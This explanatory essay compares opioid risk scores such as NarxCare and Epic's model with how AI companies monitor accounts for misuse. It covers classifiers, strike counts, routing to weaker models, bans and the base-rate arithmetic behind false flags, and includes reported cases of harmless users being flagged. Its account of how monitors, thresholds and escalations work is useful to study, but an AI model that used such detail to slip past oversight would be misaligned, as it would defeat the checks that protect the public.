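# Harms from flagging users as risky in AI misuse detection systems

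## Opioid risk scores and why they are compared with AI account flags

Companies that offer large AI models to the public try to keep people from using them for fraud, hacking or weapons. The simplest safeguard is to check each request on its own and either answer or refuse it. Increasingly, companies also judge the account behind the requests. They collect signals over time, flag users who look dangerous, and then slow, limit, ban or report them. A correct flag may prevent a serious crime, but when a flag is mistaken, someone who has done nothing wrong loses a useful tool and may never learn why.

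Public evidence about flagging AI accounts is recent and thin, but American medicine has a longer record of flagging people as risky. Opioids, such as morphine, oxycodone, fentanyl and heroin, relieve severe pain, but an overdose can kill. For about a decade, US doctors and pharmacists have consulted opioid risk scores, which are numbers computed from prescription or health records that purport to show a patient's risk of misusing opioids, becoming addicted or overdosing. A clinician who sees a high score has to decide whether to supply the drug to a patient who may be in pain, in danger from the drug, or both.

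### Where the prescription data come from

The best-known scores use data from prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs), which are US states' records of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each patient. *Dosing Discrimination* (Oliva, 2022) traces the first PDMP to a 1914 New York law that required pharmacists to report prescriptions for cocaine, heroin, morphine, opium and codeine to the state health department. New York loosened the rules three years later over concern that they were contributing to the illegal market. California started a system in 1939 under its Bureau of Narcotic Enforcement, and eight more states followed between 1943 and 1988. In all of these systems, the doctor filled out a paper form from the state in duplicate or triplicate, and the pharmacist sent the state a copy.

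The modern databases date mostly from the early 2000s. As abuse of prescription painkillers climbed, the US Department of Justice and its Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began to fund electronic systems that could expose "doctor shopping", or collecting the same drug from several doctors. Twenty-seven states adopted a database between 2000 and 2010, and every state has since authorised one. Each entry lists the drug, the quantity, the number of days it should last, the date, the prescriber, the pharmacy, and the patient's name, address and date of birth. Oliva, a critic of these systems, stresses their police origins. The programmes' own training and technical assistance centre, which Oliva quotes, agrees that the earliest ones served mainly to enforce drug laws.

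Clinicians began using the databases later. No state required prescribers to check them before 2007, but many states now do. Clinicians therefore had to read long lists of past prescriptions during appointments. In the early 2010s, the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which had just linked the states' databases, developed a program called NARxCHECK that condensed the list into a score. Appriss Health (now Bamboo Health) acquired NARxCHECK in 2014 and turned it into NarxCare.

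According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare. More than 40 states and territories use the company's underlying database software, which does not by itself include the scores. Some critics give figures above 40 for NarxCare, probably because they are counting the database software.

### How NarxCare works

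NarxCare shows a clinician separate three-digit "Narx Scores" for narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions for that type of drug. The first two digits show how the patient compares with everyone else in the home state's database on the number of prescribers used, the number of pharmacies used, the total dose (or days of supply, for stimulants), and the number of days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. The software measures each of these over the last two months, six months, one year and two years, and converts each result into a rank from 0 to 99.

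Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) gives the example of an invented patient who used six prescribers and four pharmacies in the past 60 days alone. Over four time periods, the patient's ranks average 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. Opioid dose counts three times, overlaps twice and the rest once, so the weighted average is 504 divided by 8, or 63. The number of active opioid prescriptions, in this case two, is added as the last digit, making the narcotic score 632. About 78 percent of patients score below 200, and only about 1 percent score 600 or higher.

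Half of the score's weight comes from doses and half from what Bamboo Health calls behaviours. A patient on a high dose from one doctor and one pharmacy can score in the same middle range as a patient who collects small doses from many doctors and pharmacies. Bamboo Health acknowledges this and tells clinicians that they can identify the pattern behind a score only by checking the underlying records.

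The Overdose Risk Score, also three digits, is calculated differently. Bamboo Health fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted characteristics and converts the sum into odds. The training data came from one Midwestern state from 2013 to 2016 and included more than 5,000 people who died of an unintentional overdose and 500,000 patients who received controlled drugs and did not die of an overdose. Of the model's ten inputs, a history of taking medication for opioid addiction has the most weight, at about 30 percent. High-risk prescriptions in the past year, such as fentanyl patches or extended-release morphine, account for 19 percent, being male for 16 percent, and the number of pharmacies for 10 percent. Age, overlapping prescriptions and having more than six opioid prescriptions in a year account for up to about 6 percent each, and the other three inputs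 for less than 1 percent each.

A score can rise for reasons that have little to do with opioids. In one of Bamboo Health's examples, a 56-year-old man with a single testosterone prescription scores 320 because of his age and sex. That score is not extreme, since about 90 percent of patients score below 400. The weights for age and sex are also odd, because the company matched the people who died with survivors on both characteristics, and matching normally removes the differences from which a model could learn such weights.

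Clinicians may see yes-or-no flags alongside the scores. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) lists three defaults: more than five prescribers of controlled drugs in any 365 days, more than four pharmacies in any 90 days, and a high average opioid dose over two years combined with an even higher peak. State officials can replace these with their own thresholds. The results appear on a web portal or in the clinic's or pharmacy's existing software, and some systems put the scores next to the patient's height, weight and allergies. A coloured arc shows where the Overdose Risk Score falls, and a label reads "above average" for any patient who scores higher than three quarters of a reference population.

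Two other tools have similar names. Epic, the health-records company behind the MyChart patient app, developed an Opioid Risk Score in 2019. According to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, it uses the patient's medical record to predict a first diagnosis of opioid addiction, or an overdose, within a year. In *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) found that it identified about 8 percent of the patients who went on to have either. The Opioid Risk Tool is older and simpler. A clinician goes through its questionnaire with the patient before starting or continuing opioid treatment, whereas NarxCare computes its scores without asking the patient anything. The revised version, on the US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Opioid Risk Tool* page, gives one point each for factors such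 as a family history of alcohol abuse, a personal history of drug abuse, depression, or being between 16 and 45. Three points mean high risk.

### A prompt or a verdict

Bamboo Health describes NarxCare as an aid to reading the database. The company says the Overdose Risk Score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose. The score identifies similarities between the patient's record and the records of people who did, and the clinician is supposed to look further. The manual repeatedly warns against treating a score as the "sole justification" for supplying or refusing a drug. It also acknowledges that the calculation leaves out mental illness, lung disease and earlier overdoses, all of which affect the risk.

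Appriss Health (2019), as the company was then called, advertised "Predictive Risk Scores" for overdose and addiction. Texas PMP's *Overdose Risk Score*, an older tutorial for Texas clinicians, presented the number as the risk of unintentional overdose death, on a scale designed so that the risk doubled about every 100 points. The company's wording is more careful today, but the method is still a regression that separates people who died from people who did not. Statisticians would ordinarily call that a predictive model, however its maker recommends using the result.

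Critics doubt that clinicians treat the scores only as a prompt. Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023), doctors and researchers who work with patients in pain, argue in *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* that a number embedded in the medical record looks like established science, and that a clinician who fears prosecution will find it hard to overrule. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found that the company's marketing material offered the score only for "raising awareness", while its user guides recommended particular actions for particular score ranges. At least some clinicians have treated the score as a decision. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, a patient said that an Indiana nurse practitioner had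 refused her opioids because her Narx Score was "so high".

The complaint about secrecy is now only partly fair. Bamboo Health has published the inputs and their approximate weights, which is more than many makers of such software do, but outsiders still cannot get the full model or the data behind it. Oliva writes that the company uses criminal records and histories of sexual trauma, while Bamboo Health says that no part of NarxCare has ever contained either. The published list of ten inputs supports the company, at least for the current Overdose Risk Score. But the suspicion had some basis, because according to the 2019 product sheet, the predictive scores might include medical claims and other data from outside the prescription database.

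The complaint about evidence is stronger. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all on small groups of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, about as good as counting simple red flags. Nobody had tested whether showing it to clinicians made patients safer, but the US Veterans Health Administration ran randomised evaluations of its own opioid risk tool, STORM.

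### How to measure a flag's mistakes

An invented example helps explain the terms used to judge these systems. Suppose a system scores 1,000 people, 10 of whom are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people scored who have, or will have, what the system is meant to detect, here 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. Sensitivity, which AI companies often call recall, is the share of dangerous people whom the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of harmless people whom it does not flag, here 891 of 990, or 90 percent. The other 99 harmless people are false positives. Positive predictive value (PPV), which AI companies often call precision, is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5 percent.

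People use "false positive rate" to mean either the share of harmless people who get flagged (10 percent in the table) or the share of flags that are wrong (more than 92 percent). A company can truthfully quote the smaller figure even when most of the people it flags are harmless.

All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the system or its operator acts. If a higher threshold left 5 dangerous and 20 harmless people flagged, PPV would rise to 20 percent, but the system would miss half of the dangerous people.

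Bamboo Health reports that its Overdose Risk Score had a precision, or PPV, of 73 percent in a test in a second state, with a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 73 percent. Those three figures are consistent only if about half of the people scored had died of an overdose. In the test sample, about 400 people had died and about 32,000 had not. At that base rate, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of roughly 3 percent.

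The results from the second state give another reason for doubt. In the original data, the odds of overdose death were 182 times as high for patients who scored between 500 and 599 as for patients who scored below 200. In the second state, the odds were 4.8 times as high for patients at 500 or above, hardly more than the 3.8 for patients between 200 and 299. Bamboo Health points out that few patients in the sample scored that high, and only about 30 of the deaths were in that group. But even the upper end of the margin of error for that group is 8.7, far below 182.

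Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model from the public documentation, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. Their versions reached a precision of between 0.01 and 0.32, against the 0.75 they took as the company's benchmark. They suggest that undisclosed inputs or data processing might explain the difference. Lower base rates probably explain some of it. The outcome they looked for occurred in about 1 percent of the Californian patients and about one in nine of the insured ones, and precision falls steeply when the base rate drops from a half to levels like these. The two sets of figures are also only loosely comparable because the rebuilt versions predicted addiction treatment and recorded opioid harms, not deaths.

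### What the two kinds of flag have in common

Opioid risk scores are compared with AI account flags because the people involved are in similar positions. The danger is rare in both fields, since most patients who take opioids will not die of an overdose and most people who use an AI model are not planning an attack. Patients cannot open NarxCare to see their scores, though they can ask the state for the prescription data behind them, and AI companies do not generally show users how they have been rated. Whoever acts on the score has reason to fear blame. A doctor may worry about the DEA, which uses prescription data to look for suspicious prescribers, and an AI company may worry about headlines linking its model to a crime. Doctors also control access to pain relief, as AI companies do to a tool for work, study or research, and refusing access usually harms the one who refuses much less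 than the person turned away.

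## How AI companies turn requests into a judgement about an account

AI companies say they judge whole accounts partly because a single message can reveal too little. OpenAI argues in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message may look harmless alone, while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more worrying. US states had a similar reason, among others, for building prescription databases, since no single prescription reveals that a patient is getting drugs from several doctors.

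A serious attack on a computer network involves many steps, and most of them resemble ordinary security work, because firms also look for weaknesses in their own networks and test whether an intruder could exploit them. In the system card (safety report) for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the best way to assess the most serious cyber risks is to look at whole operations rather than separate actions.

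OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related argument about biological weapons. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to build one would need repeated help with their particular problems, so it worries less about one dangerous answer getting past its safeguards than about a person who keeps asking for help.

These arguments about what an attacker would need are plausible, but they don't show how many attackers a company catches by watching accounts. A longer history can also clear someone, since a question about poisons looks less suspicious after forty pages of a detective novel. But each AI company sees only what happens on its own services, so it has a less complete history than a prescription database does.

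### What the systems look for

OpenAI analyses both what users write and how they behave. Its tools include classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories, and reasoning models, which can work through a conversation before producing a result. It also uses blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. The company's list ends with "other monitoring systems", which could cover payment details and location, though the list mentions neither.

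OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, so it must have some way of linking accounts, but it has not described the method. It does see value in identity data. Its *Safety best practices* advises businesses that build products on its models to make people log in, and suggests that asking for a credit card or ID card would reduce the risk further.

The process is easier to follow for hacking and biology, where OpenAI checks conversations in two stages. First, a fast classifier determines whether the content relates to either subject. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI set the threshold to catch at least 90 percent of cyber content. This stage doesn't assess danger, so a student's homework on passwords may pass to the second stage along with a real attack.

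Second, a reasoning model compares the material with a written list of categories. The list for GPT-5.3-Codex started with low-risk "dual-use" work, meaning legitimate work that could also help an attacker. The next level up was high-risk dual-use work, such as large-scale scanning for weaknesses, followed by actions that would harm someone else's system. If an answer falls into a high-risk category, the system can block it.

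OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced another type of classifier, which monitors the numerical patterns inside a model while it writes. If the patterns suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check has finished.

OpenAI tested the February version of the reasoning monitor on cases labelled by cybersecurity experts. The test was deliberately difficult, consisting of borderline cases and tricks that had fooled an earlier version, so its results do not measure how often the monitor errs in everyday use. On users' prompts, the monitor had a sensitivity of 78 percent and a PPV of 37 percent. On the model's answers, the figures were 89 percent and 24 percent, so about three of every four answers that it flagged belonged in a lower category. OpenAI said that it had put safety first by choosing to catch more dangerous requests,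 even though this meant more mistakes.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a sensitivity of 81 percent for cyber content and 95 percent for biology, again on a difficult test set, but gave no PPV with these figures. It did acknowledge a downside for harmless users. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models.

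### How flags add up

Each of these checks covers a single message or answer, but OpenAI also uses the results to judge the account. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it tracked each account's total risk through "strikes" that could lead to an expert review. By July 2026, it also had automated systems that searched for unsafe patterns across conversations. A strike count rises with every alarm the monitor raises, including false ones, while a search for patterns could in principle reveal that ten flagged requests all came from the same university course.

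OpenAI counts different patterns as worrying in different subjects. In cybersecurity, its examples include repeated attempts to chain exploits (ways to take advantage of security flaws) and large-scale searches for flaws. In biology, it looks for repeated attempts to get practical help that its rules forbid. It has not published how much a strike counts, whether a serious one counts for more than a borderline one, or when a strike expires.

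*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a complete method for adding up evidence across a user's conversations. Experts first list the components that someone would need for each type of attack. For each conversation, the system marks a component 1 if the model produced it and 0 if it didn't. It then merges the user's conversations by keeping every 1, and flags the user once the merged record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

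Suppose an attack has eight components and the threshold for a flag is half of them. If a user's conversation on Monday gives 10010000 and one on Thursday gives 00010100, the merged record is 10010100. That record has three components, because the one that appeared on both days counts only once. A fourth would trigger a flag.

Isak and Dressman chose this design because the alternatives lose information. An average would hide a few suspicious conversations among hundreds of harmless ones. A running summary has to omit details before anyone can know which will matter. They also track the model's output separately from what the user claimed to want, since anyone can claim to be a student.

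The design has drawbacks for honest users, though. Nothing ever leaves the record, whereas old prescriptions drop out of a Narx Score after two years. The total can therefore only rise, and someone who uses a model for years on varied technical work might reach the threshold by accident. Honest explanations don't lower the total either, so a security tester who truthfully describes the job gets no more credit than a criminal who tells the same story. OpenAI has not said whether its own system resembles *Magnet*.

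### Thresholds and human reviewers

When an account reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds for cyber or biological risk, the company may start a deeper automated review. People look at the account only "in certain cases". OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had already described a similar sequence, in which filters blocked an answer, automated systems reviewed what had happened, and human reviewers stepped in when necessary.

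OpenAI promises a fuller assessment of accounts and conversations flagged for suspected violence. Trained staff read the surrounding messages and consider how the user has behaved over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for a more detailed review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user meant.

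Reviewers also have limited time. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI listed the monitor's low precision among the remaining risks, because many false positives could delay the discovery of real attackers. Even a company that cares only about catching criminals therefore has a reason to reduce false positives.

In medicine, a clinician always decides, at least formally, whether a score leads to a refusal, whereas OpenAI's milder measures can take effect before anyone has looked at the account. But a slower answer from a chatbot does much less harm than untreated pain, and having a person approve every delay would be impractical.

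The two fields also differ in how much outsiders know about the thresholds. Bamboo Health publishes NarxCare's default thresholds, but OpenAI has published no such numbers for accounts, saying only that thresholds vary between products and will change over time. OpenAI also withholds parts of its internal safeguards report because they might help attackers. That is a good reason to hide the exact number of requests that triggers a ban, but a weaker reason not to tell users whether an old flag still counts against them.

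### From slower answers to a ban

The mildest measure is a delay. According to OpenAI, if its systems flag many of an account's recent cyber or biology requests as potentially risky, this can lead to extra checks on every request from the account. Even a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, may then take longer. OpenAI designed the checks to apply across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, so a programmer's work in Codex can slow down their private conversations in ChatGPT.

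The user sees a message about additional safety checks. OpenAI stresses that the message does not by itself mean that anyone has broken its rules. If the check finds a problem, the answer does not appear. The extra checks are temporary and end once the user's recent activity no longer looks risky, but new activity can extend them, and OpenAI does not say how long they usually last.

Users who don't want to wait can sometimes retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI automatically sent some high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex requests to a weaker model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a software developer's blog post (Vaughan, 2026), reports that after repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of an account's requests to the older GPT-5.2. According to Vaughan's summary of OpenAI's documentation, this lasted until the restriction lifted or the user resolved the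 flags through trusted access, OpenAI's programme for verified professionals. The newer approach gives users more control, though someone with a deadline may feel they have little choice between a slow answer and a worse one.

A less visible measure changes how the model behaves. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with a second, stricter set of limits for accounts it considers higher risk. In cybersecurity, these limits rule out most of the dual-use help the model normally gives. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers because of their earlier requests. OpenAI also lets its monitoring systems examine more context for higher-risk users.

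OpenAI may also prompt the user to apply for trusted access, cut off the model's most advanced cyber or biology capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. For rule-breaking in general, OpenAI can issue a warning, suspend the account temporarily or close it permanently. A warning does not itself restrict the account, but further violations can lead to closure.

OpenAI does not have to go through these measures in order. It warns users and gives them a chance to correct the problem only for some violations. When it decides that someone has committed a bannable offence, such as using its tools to help commit violence, it aims to cut off access immediately. In a few cases, it also contacts the police.

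### When the customer is a business

Many people use OpenAI's models without an OpenAI account, through another company's product that sends their requests to the model over an application programming interface (API). The thousands of people who use a homework app may look like one customer to OpenAI, so one student's misconduct can endanger access for all of them.

OpenAI says it sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If it repeatedly rates an organisation's requests as high-risk, it returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

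OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also mentions a seven-day period. Customers temporarily lose access to the company's most capable cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and those who need access back "before the 7-day period ends" can contact support. Seven days seems to be the length of the restriction here, whereas in the GPT-5 sequence it is the time a business has to solve the problem.

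OpenAI tries to prevent collective punishment with the safety identifier, a code that a business attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. Each user's code should stay the same. OpenAI advises businesses to create it by hashing the user's email address or username, which produces a string of characters that does not directly reveal the original. OpenAI can then connect requests to one person without learning who they are.

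Suppose a student on the homework app starts asking suspicious questions about toxins. OpenAI can first hold back the answers to that student while it runs more checks. If it becomes highly confident that the student has broken its rules, it can block the student's identifier without affecting the other students. Every later GPT-5 request with that identifier then fails, and OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier.

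The cybersecurity rules give businesses a further reason to adopt identifiers. If a business supplies them, OpenAI may cut off a single user after human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation, and it makes no similar promise to review the case first.

Identifiers are optional, and a business that uses them has to send the code separately to each of OpenAI's APIs. It also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If violations continue, the whole organisation can still lose access.

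The identifiers reduce the harm to bystanders, but they also allow OpenAI to judge people who have never signed up for its services and may not know that it is involved. Without the identifiers, the homework app's traffic would mix many people's requests together, and OpenAI would find it much harder to build a history of any one student.

OpenAI has agreed not to retain data from some business customers. For these customers, it also blocks individual cyber requests that look suspicious, sometimes in the middle of an answer, presumably to make up for the history it cannot keep. It can still restrict the user or the whole organisation when suspicious activity passes a threshold.

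### How Anthropic handles flagged requests

In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains what happens to a single flagged request. The company says classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, as well as everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore set off a classifier with text that somebody else wrote.

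When a classifier flags a cyber request as potentially high-risk, the system may pass it to Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model. Opus 5.5 similarly passes sensitive biology requests to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or choose a weaker model themselves.

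After the switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user changes it back. Even then, the original request is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. The effects last longer than those of a request-level check, but they don't carry over to a new conversation as an account-level score would.

Anthropic says it is also using "a range of account trust signals" as it tries to block fewer legitimate requests. A user with a good history might therefore get more freedom, whereas OpenAI sets stricter limits for risky accounts. Anthropic does not explain what the signals are. If they include signals such as account age or a business subscription, new users and people who can't afford to pay would presumably benefit less.

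Anthropic also warns API customers based on "ongoing thresholds" of violations across the customer's entire account, and it may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy. Like OpenAI, it can put a whole organisation on hold, in Anthropic's case because of unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing then see a notice when they log in and can ask for a review.

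### Bans that have nothing to do with danger

AI companies can ban users without suspecting them of a crime. Anthropic also bans accounts created in places where it does not offer its service, and it sends these users to the same appeal form as people banned for misuse. OpenAI's warnings cover spam and the misuse of API keys (the codes that give software access to a model) as well as harmful content. It can close accounts for fraud or for account sharing that its terms forbid.

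Some restrictions protect the user. OpenAI sends suspicious-activity alerts when someone else may have accessed an account, and sharing the account with a friend or colleague can trigger them. OpenAI treats locks for suspected unauthorized access as separate from safety suspensions. It also has a separate procedure for accounts it disables because the owner did not complete a required age or identity check.

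Other safeguards protect the company. Anthropic runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, alongside its classifiers for cyber and biology. It calls this category "distillation", which means training one model on the output of another. The user sees a blocked request in either case, although copying a commercial product is a very different offence from planning an attack.

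These differences matter when counting mistakes, because a total number of banned accounts combines suspected attackers with spammers and people who signed up in the wrong country. The likely errors also differ. A company enforcing a location rule has to get one fact right, but to ban someone for planning an attack, it has to infer the person's intentions from a series of messages.

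## Why most people flagged for a rare danger are harmless

Any system that infers people's intentions will make some mistakes. If the danger is rare, even a low rate of mistakes produces more false flags than true ones, because harmless people far outnumber dangerous ones. The clearest real example comes from medicine, where researchers could compare a score with what later happened to the patients.

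### A test on 700,000 patients

Hooker and colleagues checked Epic's Opioid Risk Score against the later medical records of 704,764 patients aged 18 to 75 who had visited primary care clinics between April 2021 and December 2022. None had a diagnosis of opioid addiction at the start. Over the next 12 months, 2,362, or about 0.3 percent, received that diagnosis or had an opioid overdose. Epic's software had rated 2,665 patients as high-risk.

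| | Diagnosis or overdose | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,402 | 704,764 |

The row totals come from Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*. The paper's abstract lists four more harmless patients, but its figures add up to 704,768, four more than the researchers studied.

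The score had a sensitivity of 7.8 percent, a specificity of 99.65 percent and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 6.9 percent. It wrongly flagged only about one in 280 harmless patients, but 93 percent of its flags were wrong. It classified 99.3 percent of patients correctly, while software that never flagged anyone would have classified 99.7 percent correctly.

These percentages are easy to mix up. The software missed 92.2 percent of diagnoses and overdoses (2,177 of 2,362), but Anson calls this a "false positive rate of 92.2%" for the high-risk group. The share of flags that were wrong happens to be close to that figure.

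The flag did carry information. Before anyone looked at the score, the odds that a patient would have an overdose or a diagnosis were about 1 to 297. For a flagged patient they were about 1 to 13, roughly 22 times as high. A doctor would have good reason to look more closely at a flagged patient, but not to assume that the patient was addicted.

Hooker and colleagues describe the score's ability to rank patients by risk as excellent, based on a c-statistic of 0.815. This means that a randomly chosen patient who had an overdose or diagnosis will have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 81.5 percent of the time. Because the c-statistic compares patients one pair at a time, it doesn't reflect how rare the outcome is. The clinics had 702,402 patients who did not go on to have an overdose or diagnosis. On average, about 18.5 percent of them, or 130,000 people, ranked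 higher than a patient who did.

According to Filter, Epic designed the score to have a low PPV, with only about one in ten flagged patients having an overdose or diagnosis. The actual figure, one in 14, is not far below that. Hooker told Filter that this was too many false alarms for clinical practice, but found the missed cases more worrying.

Whether one in 14 is good enough depends on what the clinician does next. Giving all 14 patients naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, costs little and might save a life, but taking away their pain medication harms the 13 who were not going to have an overdose or diagnosis that year, and may not help the other one.

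The real PPV may be somewhat higher than 6.9 percent. Some of the 2,480 patients may have had an undiagnosed addiction, and if clinicians saw the score and acted on it, they may have prevented some overdoses. Neither possibility seems likely to explain most of the false alarms.

Other opioid models have the same problem. *Wisdom of the CROUD* (2020) presents a score for patients who are about to receive their first opioid, about 0.15 percent of whom develop an addiction. At a threshold of 11 points, the score identifies 51 percent of the patients who develop an addiction, with a PPV of 0.4 percent. At 23 points, the PPV rises to 1.1 percent, which means about 99 of every 100 flagged patients still don't develop an addiction, and the score identifies only 13 percent of those who do.

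Better software helps only up to a point. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Algorithms for Predicting Opioid Overdose Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2019) describes models with a c-statistic above 0.90 whose positive predictive value (PPV) was still low. The models were much better at ruling people out, placing three quarters of patients in a low-risk group that had almost no overdoses. The medium- and high-risk groups included more than 90 percent of the people who overdosed.

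### The arithmetic of rare dangers

The formula for PPV follows from counting the two kinds of flag. The share of all people who are dangerous and flagged is the sensitivity times the base rate. The share who are harmless and flagged is one minus the specificity, times one minus the base rate. PPV is the first share divided by the sum of both:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

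This is an application of Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. For Epic's score, the calculation is 0.00026 ÷ (0.00026 + 0.00352) = 0.069, or 6.9 percent.

In the shorter version of this calculation, the odds that a flagged person is dangerous equal the odds before the flag multiplied by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). That multiplier measures how much evidence a flag provides, and for Epic's score it is the 22 mentioned above.

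Suppose an AI company has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people planning a serious attack. Its system has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, far better than any of the opioid scores. It flags 900 of the attackers. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,999,000 accounts, which is about 100,000 harmless people. The PPV is 0.9 percent, so the system flags about 111 harmless users for every attacker it flags.

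A flag from this system multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by 900, which makes it about 40 times as strong as a flag from Epic's. But attackers are about 335 times as rare in this example as overdoses and diagnoses were among the patients, so a flagged user is still less likely to be an attacker than a flagged patient was to overdose or be diagnosed.

Catching more attackers would barely change the share of flags that are correct. Even if the system caught every attacker, it would add only 100 correct flags to the 100,000 mistaken ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless accounts. Testing for that level of accuracy would be difficult, because the company would need to examine hundreds of thousands of accounts that it was confident were harmless.

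The number of attackers in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If one account in 1,000 were dangerous, the same system would produce 90,000 correct flags and about 99,900 mistaken ones, so nearly half would be right. Spam and petty fraud may well be that common. The share of mistaken flags is highest for the rarest offences, such as building a biological weapon, which are also the most important to catch.

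The system is still useful with a PPV of 0.9 percent. There are 1,000 attackers among the company's 100 million accounts, and the system narrows the search to about 101,000 accounts that include 900 of them. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 17,000 hours, or eight people working full-time for a year. A large company can afford that, but banning all 101,000 accounts without review would be much cheaper.

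A second check can sharply raise the PPV. Suppose reviewers recognise 90 percent of the remaining attackers and mistake 1 percent of the remaining harmless users for attackers. They would ban 810 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people, raising the PPV from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. This works only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's. A reviewer who sees the same few alarming messages, without the project they belong to, may well make the same mistake.

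### What happens when flags accumulate

Whether mistakes are independent also matters when a company adds up flags on one account. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests, at random. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests has about a 37 percent chance of never being flagged (0.999 to the power of 1,000). About 63 percent of such users will have at least one flag.

Requiring several flags before acting greatly reduces the problem, at least for people who don't use the model much. The threshold of three in this table is only an example.

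| Harmless requests | Chance of at least one false flag | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.7% |

If flags never expire, a count like this eventually catches anyone who uses the model enough. This may happen quickly to a programmer using a coding agent, which can send many requests during a single task. Counting flags as a share of requests, or only over a recent period, would avoid penalising people for heavy use.

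Neither change would help people whose harmless work regularly resembles an attack. A security specialist's requests might trigger the monitor 5 percent of the time because of their subject. After 200 requests, the specialist can expect ten false flags and has a 99.8 percent chance of at least three. An ordinary user with a false flag rate of 0.1 percent has about a 0.1 percent chance of at least three after the same number of requests. The specialist's rate per request is 50 times as high, but the specialist is almost 900 times as likely to reach the threshold of three flags.

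Suppose a million harmless people each send 200 requests, and 1 percent of them are specialists like this one. If the company restricted users after one flag, it would restrict about 180,000 ordinary users and all 10,000 specialists. If it waited for three flags, it would restrict only about 1,100 ordinary users but still almost all of the specialists. The total number of mistakes would fall by more than 90 percent, which the company could fairly call a success, but nine out of ten of the people it still restricted by mistake would be specialists.

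Requiring repeated flags filters out random errors, so a larger share of the remaining errors are systematic. Repeated flags distinguish attackers from ordinary users well, because attackers trigger the monitor again and again, but they cannot distinguish attackers from harmless people who trigger it for the same reasons. Another hundred flags of the same kind would not help. Only different evidence would, such as proof of where someone works. Who is most likely to be mistaken for an attacker in this way depends on what the system measures.

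Systematic errors occur in practice. *The Executive Brief's Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes the experience of Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a research institute within the Gates Foundation. Famulare reported that essentially every session he started with the newly released Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool switched immediately to a weaker model, even when his only message was "hello!" and no files were open. Since the greeting was harmless, something else that stayed the same across sessions probably triggered the flag. The flag affected only which model answered, but if Anthropic had banned users after three such flags, three greetings would have been enough for a ban.

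### Which error rates AI companies publish

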